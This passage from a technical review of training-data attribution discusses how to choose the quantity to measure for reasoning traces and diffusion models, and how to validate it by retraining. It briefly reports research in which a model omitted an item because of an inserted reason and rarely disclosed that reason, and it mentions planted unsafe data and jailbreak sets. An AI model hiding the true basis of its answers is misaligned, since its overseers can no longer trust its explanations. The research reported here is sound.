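Kou and colleagues then changed the training mixture, replacing easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard coding tasks with easy ones. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20%, and accuracy on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. These results are more useful than the scores alone because they test the ranking against real accuracy. But the AIME gain amounts to only three of the year's 30 problems, and the LiveCodeBench gain to about six out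 of 400.

To score a sentence s within a training trace z, they delete it and recompute the influence of the whole example:

I(s) = I(z) − I(z without s)

The difference includes both the sentence's effect as text to be learned and its effect as context for later text. By this measure, the most notable sentences try another approach after the trace has reached a correct answer. Other researchers have called this overthinking, but these sentences had a positive influence here on both mathematics and code.

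Kou and colleagues split the training gradient by predicted token to measure the influence of single tokens. Logical connectors in ordinary language had the most influence on mathematics, and syntax markers had the most influence on code. Both are also common in correct mathematical and coding responses. Training on "therefore" makes "therefore" more probable in the measured responses, whether or not it helps the model reach the right result. The same applies to exploratory sentences if the measured responses contain them. Measuring the probability of the correct answer over all traces would remove much of this effect, because a connector would then count only if it made correct answers more likely than incorrect ones.

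### Measuring only the answer, after the model's own steps

In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) measured only the final answer. They trained small transformers on chains of three additions using the numbers 0 to 30, with sums wrapping back to 0 after 30. For example, a chain that starts at 2 and adds 4, 7 and 3 gives 6, 13 and finally 16. They divided the training data into groups that each taught particular additions, and retrained the model on many subsets of these groups.

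For each retrained model, φ was the log-probability of the correct final number after the model had written its own intermediate numbers, choosing the most probable number each time. The models had to write their own steps because, if given the correct intermediate numbers, 6 and 13, they would have needed only the last addition to produce 16, and the groups that taught the earlier additions would have seemed irrelevant. Datamodels can handle this φ even though it jumps whenever an intermediate number changes.

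The choice also affects which attribution method works. A correct answer requires every addition in the chain, so a group that teaches one addition is of little use if the data for another is missing. An ordinary datamodel cannot represent this dependence because it gives each group a fixed coefficient. Heidari and colleagues instead used a tensor network, a compact combination of products in which a group's effect can depend on which others are present. With 24 groups and 1,024 retrained models, the linear datamodel's squared error was 67% of the variance in the outcomes, compared with 26% for the best method without a tensor network and 7% for the best tensor network.

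Scoring the correct steps in sequence would probably have suited the linear datamodel better, because each step would have depended mainly on its own addition and the log-probabilities of the steps add up. Measuring only final answers should therefore produce stronger interactions between training examples, at least when each step depends on different data. On more ordinary fine-tuning tasks, tensor networks had a smaller and less consistent advantage.

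### Measuring the steps and the answer together

*MathaMAGICal* measured the average loss over every number the model had to write, in both the reasoning steps and the final answer. It separately recorded how many problems the model solved. The models were trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, which included worked examples, isolated facts, verbal procedures and code traces. The 200 test problems each required an addition followed by a multiplication, an order that never appeared in training.

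Influence scores can be well validated for loss before a model answers any problem correctly. At an early checkpoint, the model with 152 million parameters solved none of the 200 problems, but influence scores over the next 100 training steps predicted changes in its loss almost perfectly, with a median linear datamodeling score of 0.99.

Worked examples and isolated facts made up more than twice their expected share of the most helpful 5% of training blocks, and also of the most harmful 5%. Ruis and colleagues found a similar pattern for code, which was overrepresented at both ends of their rankings for reasoning. A strong presence at the top of a ranking therefore does not show that a type of data helps overall. To find out, the *MathaMAGICal* team deleted each type of data and continued training:

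| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |

The result for worked examples is hard to interpret because they were the only training data in the test's format, so removing them took away that format as well as examples of chained calculation. The isolated facts had neither the format nor the chaining, so the loss of 22 problems is better evidence that arithmetic content mattered.

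### Do written traces cause answers?

Documents that shape a model's reasoning trace help explain its answer only if the trace affects the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting text into the traces of three reasoning models. They asked for short lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where one item appeared in over 99% of normal responses. They then started the trace with a reason to leave that item out. Across 45,000 samples, the share of responses that included the item fell by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason.

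The experiment shows that a trace can control the answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary reasoning, because the inserted text was close to a direct instruction. Hao and colleagues also asked the models why they had omitted the item. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it in only 5% of cases. An analyst should not rely on a model's later explanation to decide which part of a trace to measure.

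*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a more suitable test for natural traces. The test cuts the trace after each sentence, makes the model answer immediately, and checks whether the model is confident and already gives the answer it would give after the full trace. Once both are true, further reasoning may have no effect on the answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how the log-probability of each step depends on the steps before it, and reports that the first and last steps have a special influence.

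Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to treating traces as a record of reasoning. They accept that writing intermediate tokens improves performance, but argue from a survey of experiments that the answer often does not follow logically from the trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) likewise separates whether an answer is correct from whether the trace is a valid derivation of it. This objection is compatible with the results of Hao and colleagues, since an invalid argument can still change what the model writes next. But it is a reason not to treat a document as the source of a piece of logic merely because the document raised the probability of a logical-looking step.

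The answer's probability over all traces works as a measurement whether or not traces change the answer. If they do, ∇φ gives more weight to the traces that lead to the answer. If they don't, p(a | x, c) is the same for every trace, so p(c | x, a) equals p(c | x). The trace gradients then average to zero, as they did for the baseline in the score-function method, and only the answer's own gradients remain. In the whole-completion score, the trace gradients don't cancel, so it would still rank documents mainly by their effect on the trace.

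When sampling many long traces takes too much compute, one can use an approximation that takes less. The truncation test locates the sentence at which the answer becomes settled, and one can then measure the log-probability of that sentence or, better, its contrast with a sentence that leads to a different answer. The trace's own log-probability is the right choice when the reasoning itself is the concern, for example if a model considers deceiving its user but then answers honestly. If the final answer contradicts the trace, log p(a | x, c) becomes informative again, because the answer is then likely to be surprising given the trace.

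## Measuring generated images through stand-in quantities

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so most measurements of text start from a probability. A diffusion model, a widely used kind of image generator, doesn't compute a probability for the images it makes. During training, it learns to predict the random noise added to real images. To make an image, it starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each of up to 1,000 steps. Many paths from noise can lead to the same image, and the image's probability is the sum over all of them, which takes too much computation to calculate. One method avoids the sum by computing a probability density instead, but a density makes sense only for continuous data, and pixel values are whole numbers.

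In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) argue that the natural question is how the training data changed the probability of generating the image. In practice, analysts usually have to measure a stand-in for this probability. Let x_t be the image with noise ε added at step t, and let ε_θ(x_t, t) be the model's prediction of that noise.

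| Stand-in | How to compute it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss | Average ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² over steps and random noise | It is only loosely related to the image's probability |
| Lower bound on the log-probability (ELBO) | Weight the same squared errors differently at each step and reverse the sign | The gap between the bound and the true value can vary between models |
| Probability of the sampling path | Multiply the probabilities of the denoising steps the model took | It covers one path and requires a record of that path |
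| Log-probability through a deterministic flow | Treat denoising as a smooth, reversible process and track how it stretches space | It needs continuous pixel values, and its gradient is hard to compute |
| Output at one step | Record ε_θ(x_t, t) itself | It contains one number per pixel and colour, so the analyst must reduce it to a single number |

The first two quantities differ mainly in their weights. With a standard schedule of 1,000 steps, the lower bound gives the least noisy step about 50 times the weight of the noisiest. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) extends the approach in the last row by attributing individual steps along the path instead of the finished image.

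### Gradients of the wrong quantity

In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) found that the gradients of other quantities predicted changes in the denoising loss better than the loss's own gradient did. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from two classes, and retrained it on random subsets. They then used TRAK to predict how the loss on generated images would change. The rows below differ only in which quantity's gradient they used to predict that loss.

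| Quantity supplying the gradient | Linear datamodeling score, 10 steps sampled | Linear datamodeling score, 1,000 steps sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss | 0.051 | 0.155 |
| Lower bound on the log-probability | 0.035 | 0.058 |
| Squared length of the predicted noise | 0.162 | 0.239 |
| Average of the predicted noise over all pixels | 0.168 | 0.215 |

Nobody would ask which training images raised the average predicted noise, yet its gradient predicted the loss better than the loss's own gradient did. Zheng's team called the version with the squared length D-TRAK and offered no full theoretical explanation, but the two gradients contain a clue:

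∇‖ε − ε_θ‖² = 2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀ∇ε_θ

∇‖ε_θ‖² = 2ε_θᵀ∇ε_θ

When the model predicts the noise well, ε_θ − ε is small, so the loss gradient keeps little of the information in ∇ε_θ. The factor 1 − p has a similar effect on the gradient of the log-probability, which is one reason log-odds are easier to predict. Zheng and colleagues also tried the multiplier ηε_θ − (1 − η)ε for values of η between 0 and 1. The score was lowest at η = 0.5, which gives the loss gradient, and rose towards both ends. It rose even towards η = 0, where the multiplier is random noise, so the squared length of the prediction has no special merit. The score seems to depend on whether the two terms cancel.

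These results do not isolate the effect of the measurement function. TRAK uses the same kind of gradient for the query, the training images and the curvature, so Zheng's team changed all three at once.

### What influence functions predicted well

Mlodozeniec and colleagues varied only the query gradient. For CIFAR-2 and the full CIFAR-10, they trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training data. They measured the results on 200 images that the full model had generated. They also trained 250 models on halves of ArtBench, a collection of paintings in ten styles.

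With EK-FAC, the gradient of the loss predicted the loss better than D-TRAK did in every setting. D-TRAK's unusual quantity may therefore have partly compensated for a weakness in how TRAK estimates curvature from loss gradients. Mlodozeniec's team also trained their models for much longer, because they judged that Zheng's recipe left them undertrained.

The same mismatch appeared for the quantities closest to the image's probability. The loss gradient again predicted changes in the lower bound, and in the log-probability from the deterministic flow, better than the gradient of the quantity itself did. This may be because the lower bound puts most weight on the least noisy steps, and the loss at a noisier step often predicted changes at a less noisy step better than that step's own loss did.

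However, this substitution isn't reliable. In another test, Mlodozeniec's team halved the weight of the chosen training images instead of removing them. Influence functions should handle this smaller change better, but predictions from the noisier steps were now in the wrong direction. For roughly the 200 least noisy steps, the correct gradient failed completely.

#### Removing data rarely lowers the loss

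Influence functions predicted that removing half of the training data would lower the loss on a generated image about as often as raise it. In the retrained models, the loss nearly always rose. On CIFAR-2, the losses at steps 1, 50 and 100 rose every time.

The influence formula makes this error unavoidable for random halves. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, so their influence scores do too:

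Σ_i I_φ(z_i) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ Σ_i ∇L(z_i) = 0

The predicted effects of removing one half and removing the other half are therefore exact opposites. But removing either half leaves the model with less data, and the image came from the full model, which probably fits its own output unusually well.

The linear datamodeling score compares only ranks, so it can miss a prediction with the wrong sign. Suppose the formula predicts changes of +0.02 and −0.02 for the two halves, and the real changes are +0.05 and +0.03. The order is right, but the second sign is wrong. The attribution scores can still find important images. When Mlodozeniec's team removed the 2% or 10% of training images that scored highest for a generated image, the loss rose more than when they used competing methods to choose the images, but they tested only five generated images per setting.

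The log-probability has another problem that better estimates would not solve. With a large enough training set, the log-probability of a generated image was almost the same whichever half of the data the model was trained on. Given two images, two models almost always assigned the higher probability to the same one. The loss and the lower bound also became nearly constant. Training images can still be ranked by their effect on such a quantity, even when none of the effects matters.

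### The argument against measuring the loss

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, object to using the loss because it compares each model's prediction with the true noise, when the aim is to measure how much the original and retrained models differ from each other. Suppose the true noise in two pixels is (0, 0), the original model predicts (1, 0), and a model retrained without some images predicts (0, 1). Both have a squared error of 1, so the loss is unchanged, although the squared distance between their predictions is 2.

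Their score therefore estimates this distance, averaged over noise and steps:

average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_θ′(x_t, t)‖²

Here θ′ stands for the parameters after retraining without the training image. The test of this idea used 60 images generated with a CIFAR-2 model. Each was generated again from the same starting noise after 1,000 random training images were removed and the model was retrained. The size of the visible change correlated at 0.257 with the change in loss and at 0.485 with the change in predicted noise. With 60 images, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.1, and even the higher one leaves roughly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

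The distance is zero at the original parameters and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero and the influence formula would give every example a score of zero. Lin and colleagues instead estimate the change in the prediction and square it. The squared value shows that a training image mattered, but not whether it made the generated image more or less likely. The scores also aren't additive. If two training images shift one pixel's prediction by +1 and −1, each scores 1, but removing both leaves the prediction unchanged.

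Despite their objection, Lin's team used the denoising loss as the target when computing linear datamodeling scores. They argue that the difference in loss equals the squared distance because the retrained model's error is uncorrelated with the difference between the models. This holds for an ideal denoiser averaged over its whole training distribution, but not in general for one fixed image. If the two were equal, removing data would also always lower the loss, the opposite of what Mlodozeniec's team observed.

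Their test on the generated images themselves is more convincing. They removed the 1,000 highest-ranked training images, retrained the model and generated images again from the same noise.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score for the loss, CIFAR-2 | Median change in the image, CIFAR-2 | Median change in the image, two ArtBench styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.159 | 5.90 | 168 |
| D-TRAK | 0.257 | 8.97 | 188 |
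| Diffusion Attribution Score | 0.307 | 10.58 | 204 |

The change in a generated image is measured as the distance between pixels for CIFAR-2 and between compressed representations for ArtBench. The method that best predicted the loss also found the training images that most affected the output, so the loss was a usable stand-in for comparing these three methods.

### Later tests on the images themselves

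Since 2025, researchers have largely accepted that the choice of quantity matters. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) describes attribution as highly sensitive to this choice and criticizes the denoising loss for adding random noise to the gradients. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) directly computes how training images affect the model's denoising direction and the generated samples.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison. It defines influence by much the same distance as Lin's team, but in a form that applies to more types of diffusion model. Its test follows *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) and relies on the fact that a model retrained after random removals turns the same starting noise into almost the same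 image. This stability also made the log-probability nearly constant. Liu's team removed the top 2% of training images for each query, retrained, and measured how well the resulting changes could be distinguished from those caused by random removal. A result of 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation.

On CIFAR-10, they then changed only the quantity supplying the gradients:

| Quantity supplying the gradients | Separation from random removal |
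|---|---|
| Sum of the model's outputs | 0.835 |
| Squared length of the output | 0.814 |
| Denoising loss | 0.757 |

The loss gave the worst result even though the test no longer used it as the target. The gap between the first two rows is too small to interpret because the main result has a standard error of 0.027. Replacing the curvature estimate lowered the result to 0.792, a smaller drop than the one from switching to the loss. As in Zheng's experiments, the gradients changed for both the query and the training images.

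The best-performing quantity is also a crude stand-in. Liu and colleagues want to measure changes in the whole output, but they add up its entries to get a single number, which stays the same if one pixel's output rises by 1 and another's falls by 1. The sum is of little interest in itself, and it probably works because its gradient retains useful information about how the model responds to training.

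Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, defend using the lower bound for a different question, which is what group of training images contributed most. They report that changes in the bound correlate strongly with changes in the log-probability from the deterministic flow, though the ranking can be distorted for groups further down. They retrained a CIFAR-10 model ten times, leaving out a different class each time, and found the class whose removal most reduced the bound for each of 2,048 generated images. TRAK with the loss gradient gave the same class for 11.8% of images, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The match rate was 60.9% for D-TRAK, 66.2% for similarity between image embeddings, and 71.6% for the Diffusion Attribution Score.

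The bound is a reweighted loss, so the loss gradient failed to predict a quantity very close to the loss. Murata and colleagues reached 72.7% by fine-tuning the model to forget each class and measuring the bound again. This took two hours in total, compared with 35 hours for the Diffusion Attribution Score and 208 hours for retraining.

### Predictable quantities and relevant ones

An analyst choosing a stand-in quantity needs to know whether attribution can predict it and whether it tracks what people want to know. The linear datamodeling score tests only the first. The method in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) performs nearly as well as gradient methods by comparing patches of the generated and training images, without using the model. It gives the same ranking for every model trained on the data, so a method can do well on the benchmark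 without revealing anything specific to the model under study.

Generating the image again is closer to what most people mean by influence, but it shows only what one particular starting noise would have produced. After a painter's work is removed, that noise might give a different picture even though the original picture is still as likely as before to arise from other noise. A painter may want to know whether the model learned their style. That question isn't about a single picture or noise sample, so removing all their work as a group, as Murata's team did with classes and artistic styles, fits it better.

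Odd quantities can still be useful tools. The squared length of the predicted noise is a poor thing to explain, but analysts can use its gradient to find training images that change the output. They should then justify the ranking of those images by its effect on the outcome of interest, and report the size of that effect.

*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) builds a model from a shared base and one component per data source. Leaving out a component gives exactly the image that the same kind of model would have made without that source, so no prediction is needed. This works only for models built this way, and someone still has to decide whether a difference in pixels, subject or style counts as a change.

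## Testing whether the chosen quantity was the right one

An analyst can test a measurement function by changing the training data that its ranking picks out and checking whether the behaviour changes too. In an invented example, a company has fine-tuned an assistant on 20,000 conversations, the assistant sometimes cites reports that don't exist, and an analyst has to find the conversations responsible.

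The first step is to write the question in ordinary words, before choosing any formula: "Which training examples make the assistant invent a source when it has none?" This sentence fixes the outcome that matters, which is the share of replies with an invented source. It also suggests candidates for φ:

- **Quantity A** is the average log-probability of 50 recorded replies that contain invented sources.
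- **Quantity B** is the contrast, on the same prompts, between the invented citation and a sentence admitting that the assistant has no source.

### Comparing the rankings

The second step is to score the same training data with each candidate and compare the rankings. Suppose the rank correlation between A and B is 0.6, but their top 500 lists share only 40 conversations. Two random lists would share about 500² / 20,000 = 12.5. The correlation is fairly high because the rankings are similar for thousands of conversations that hardly matter, but the analyst would remove mostly different data depending on which candidate they used. If the top lists had nearly matched, the choice between A and B would have made little practical difference.

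Some disagreement between quantities is noise. In the bad-advice study, the same quantity computed on two training runs of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so a correlation of 0.8 between two quantities would not show that they differ.

The attribution method has to stay the same throughout, because changing it can also reorder the data. Schoenegger and Roth compared methods on five tasks, including mathematics, code and reading comprehension. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or text embeddings, tended to agree with each other but had low agreement with methods that used other kinds. This pattern was stable across tasks and models.

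Schoenegger and Roth also found almost no rank correlation between plain gradient similarity and influence functions, yet one method's scores predicted well which of two documents the other would rank higher. They conclude that methods can agree on pairs of documents without agreeing on whole rankings. However, their test fits a separate classifier for each query, and the classifier can learn that a high score from one method means a low score from the other. A perfectly reversed ranking would therefore count as perfect agreement. The two methods probably agreed on some queries and gave opposite orders on others, which averages to a correlation near zero. Rank correlation and top-k overlap are safer for comparing quantities because they don't count reversed rankings as agreement.

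### Planting examples with a known effect

The third step is to add training examples whose effect is known, or find some that are already there, and check where each candidate ranks them. *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, hid between 66 and 97 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones. One of its experiments changed only the measurement function. It computed the loss either on unsafe replies supplied with the test data or on unsafe replies that the model itself had written. The table gives the results for LESS on a 1-billion-parameter model, as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

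| Source of the unsafe conversations | Guessing | Loss on the supplied replies | Loss on the model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.010 | 0.388 | 0.097 |
| XSTest-response | 0.007 | 0.724 | 0.006 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.002 |

*DATE-LM* attributes the collapse to noisy gradients and recommends using the supplied replies. Another explanation is that the planted data caused few of the model's unsafe replies. On JailbreakBench, the model gave a fully unsafe reply 38.7% of the time after training on the planted conversations and 33.3% without them. Most of those replies would probably have been unsafe anyway, so a method that traced them correctly could rank the planted examples low. The supplied replies are easier to match because they come from the same dataset as the planted ones.

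A planted test is therefore informative only if the planted data clearly changed the model. *DATE-LM*'s test on facts meets this condition better. *DATE-LM* trained models on consistent false answers, such as Google in place of Microsoft. An 8-billion-parameter model gave the planted answer to 43.6% of test questions, compared with 1.9% without the planted data. The test traced only questions on which the model gave the planted answer every time. Sindlinger and colleagues applied the same check in their grammar study by keeping only test pairs that a model got wrong after they removed the relevant sentences.

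It also helps to plant examples that look relevant but should have the opposite effect. When *DATE-LM* added refusals of similar unsafe requests, the score for similarity between internal representations fell from 0.989 to 0.585 on the 8-billion-parameter model, while the WildGuard classifier's score barely changed.

No method did best on all of *DATE-LM*'s tasks. Gradient similarity beat keyword matching at tracing the planted facts, but models fine-tuned on the data it selected for three benchmarks did slightly worse than models fine-tuned on random selections. An analyst can't assume that a method validated on one task will work on another.

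The retraining tests on FTRACE-TREX showed that finding the examples that state a fact is different from finding the influential ones, and only retraining can settle which examples mattered. On *DATE-LM*'s version of the same data, BM25 placed 78% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS placed 17%. But removing LESS's top ten examples and retraining hurt the 1-billion-parameter model more, leaving it with 37% of the facts, compared with 49% after removing BM25's top ten.

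### Retraining despite randomness

The fourth step is to retrain without the top-scored examples, and again without an equal number of randomly chosen ones. Each case needs several runs, because two runs on the same data start from different random weights, process the examples in a different order, and end with different values of φ.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, include this randomness in what they measure. A dataset determines a probability distribution of φ over training runs, and an example's influence is how that distribution changes when the example is removed. The change can be measured as a shift in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction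 only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run, an effect that a ranking by mean influence would have missed.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give influence functions a better justification than the textbook derivation, which assumes a single best set of parameters that neural networks don't have. They prove, under milder conditions that allow many minima, that the influence formula is the long-run limit of differentiating through training, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. Shifting each trained model by its own influence estimate then gives approximate samples from the distribution of retrained models. The formula doesn't have to predict the result of one particular run, and often it can't, because removing an example can change which batches later examples fall into and send training to a different minimum, even with every random choice fixed.

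This suggests averaging scores over several trained models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on an image classifier by removing the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that looked most harmful. Accuracy improved more when they chose the images using scores averaged over ten models than when they used scores computed separately for each model.

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. If φ has standard deviation σ between runs, and each condition has n runs, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of

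σ √(2/n)

Suppose quantity A varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1. If removing one conversation lowers A by 0.01, reducing the standard error to half that effect takes 80,000 runs per condition. If removing 500 conversations lowers A by 6, five runs are plenty. Several earlier studies found almost no correlation between predicted and actual effects of removing single examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute this mainly to noise, because averages over many runs agreed well with their predictions. Such averages take a lot of compute. For example, *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 to test 50 single removals.

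Using the same starting weights and data order in both conditions can reduce noise if the paired runs stay similar. Dai and colleagues paired their runs this way in their grammar study. With five pairs, the smallest p-value possible in their test was 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. With fewer pairs, the p-value could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

*DATE-LM*'s retraining results lack these precautions. On JailbreakBench, LESS ranked the planted conversations perfectly, so its top 30 were all unsafe. When the 1-billion-parameter model was retrained without them, its rate of fully unsafe replies rose from 38.7% to 42.0%. These figures are averages over five rounds of replies, not over several training runs, and there is no random removal to compare against, so we can't tell whether the increase is noise.

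### Recording the quantity and the outcome

The fifth step is to record both φ and the outcome after retraining, on prompts that were not used to produce the ranking. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses five matched seeds and a random control, but measures perplexity on the same 50 passages used to produce the ranking. This is a fair test of whether the scores predict effects on those passages, but it can't show whether the effects extend to new ones.

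In the invented example, the analyst collects new prompts, removes 500 conversations in three different ways, and trains five models for each:

| Conversations removed | Quantity A | Quantity B | Replies with an invented source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −60.0 | 1.5 | 30% |
| Top 500 for A | −66.0 | 1.4 | 29% |
| Top 500 for B | −60.5 | 0.3 | 17% |
| Standard error of a difference | 0.6 | 0.13 | 1.3 points |

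The influence scores predicted that removing the 500 conversations with the highest scores for A would lower A by 7, and it fell by 6. The estimator worked, but A was the wrong quantity to measure, because the assistant still invented sources almost as often as before. The removed conversations were probably written in a formal, report-like style, which made the exact wording of the recorded replies more likely. Without them, the assistant invents sources in a different style. Removing the 500 conversations with the highest scores for B lowered both B and the rate of invented sources.

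If A had stayed at −60, the experiment would have said nothing about whether A was the right quantity, because it would never have changed A. The four possible results call for different responses:

| Measured quantity | Outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves as predicted | Moves | The quantity and the estimator both work for this purpose |
| Moves as predicted | Stays the same | Wrong quantity, unless the outcome is too noisy or already near 0% or 100% |
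| Stays the same | Stays the same | Poor estimator, too few examples removed, or other examples that teach the same thing |
| Stays the same | Moves | The removed examples matter, but not through this quantity |

A result of "stays the same" needs a margin of error. In the second row of the experiment, the fall of one point has a standard error of 1.3, so the data rule out a fall of more than about four points but not a smaller one. The analyst can separate the explanations in the third row of the other table by keeping φ fixed and either removing more data or switching to a more accurate estimator, such as MAGIC.

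### Evidence that scores predict interventions weakly

Published failures often leave open which of these explanations applies. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often four language models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Their φ was the average log-likelihood of suitable refusals to 300 such questions, and their outcome was the share of other unanswerable questions that the model declined. They selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data from each end of the ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights did no better.

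Replacing the selected examples' responses worked much better. Refusals made the models decline more often, and direct answers made them decline less often, with larger effects than the same rewriting of random examples. A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave these scores on the HarmBench safety test, where the unmodified model scored 0.841 and higher is safer:

| Change to the selected examples | Highest influence on refusal | Lowest influence on refusal | Random |
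|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the examples with the lowest influence should have made the model less safe, but it produced the highest score in the table.

The rewriting results show that influence scores can find good places to teach a behaviour, but not that the original responses caused it. Luo and colleagues warn against treating these results as a test of the influence formula. The deletion results are the relevant test, but for the main experiments they report only how often the models declined, not φ after retraining. It is therefore unclear whether the likelihood of the refusals stayed the same or changed without affecting behaviour.

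Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reach a broader negative conclusion. In one test, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones. The influence methods ranked a harmful example first for only 0.1% to 7.3% of harmful replies, compared with 97.7% for similarity between internal representations. All the influence methods did worse than chance, which was 8%. Something systematic must have pushed harmless examples to the top, possibly a few very large gradients. In *DATE-LM*, rescaling gradients to unit length usually improved results, which supports this explanation.

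Li and colleagues object that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data each moved the parameters by 0.13, but the harmful data raised the success rate of harmful requests by 90.7 percentage points and the harmless data raised it by 0.2. This doesn't refute the influence formula, because the formula takes the dot product of the movement and ∇φ, so it depends on the movement's direction as well as its length. If ∇φ is (1, 0), a movement of (0.13, 0) changes φ by 0.13 and a movement of (0, 0.13) doesn't change it. The objection does apply if φ is a poor guide to behaviour.

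The estimator can make large errors even when φ is exactly what the analyst wants. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that follow an example's effect through the training steps. They removed an example from one step, repeated the rest of training, and compared the actual change in validation loss with the predicted one. Both changes used the same φ, so any mismatch came from the estimator or from small numerical differences between runs.

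The largest correctable error came from existing methods' assumption that models are trained with plain gradient descent. Most modern models are trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using past gradients. Accounting for AdamW raised the scores' rank correlation with the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the corrected correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest. Errors also build up over the training steps that follow an example, so scores are less reliable for examples the model saw early. An analyst who used a high learning rate and a long training run should suspect the estimator before the choice of φ.

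### When retraining takes too much compute

An experiment that takes less compute is to continue training the finished model for a few steps on the top-ranked examples, and separately on random ones, then record φ and the outcome for both. This extends the one-step test of Chang and colleagues to the outcome itself. It can show that φ was the wrong quantity, because φ may rise while the behaviour stays the same. However, it measures the effect of seeing the examples again at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of never having seen them.

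Deng and colleagues derive an estimate of each score's error that needs no retraining, only one extra calculation with the Hessian at each step of the original run. Its rank correlation with the true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89, but they tested it only on small digit classifiers. An analyst can use the estimate to decide which scores to distrust, but not to test whether φ was the right quantity. To test that, the analyst can check whether φ and the outcome rise and fall together across existing models trained on different data.

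Agreement between two attribution methods is weaker evidence that φ was the right quantity. Two gradient methods may share the same errors, and if the analyst gives them the wrong φ, both will rank the data for it. Disagreement between a gradient method and a text-similarity method is normal and doesn't show which is wrong.

The full procedure may also be feasible on a smaller model or on the fine-tuning stage alone. A quantity that fails there is a poor candidate for the large model. Even if it succeeds, the analyst should recompute the ranking on the large model, because rankings in the bad-advice study often transferred poorly between models.
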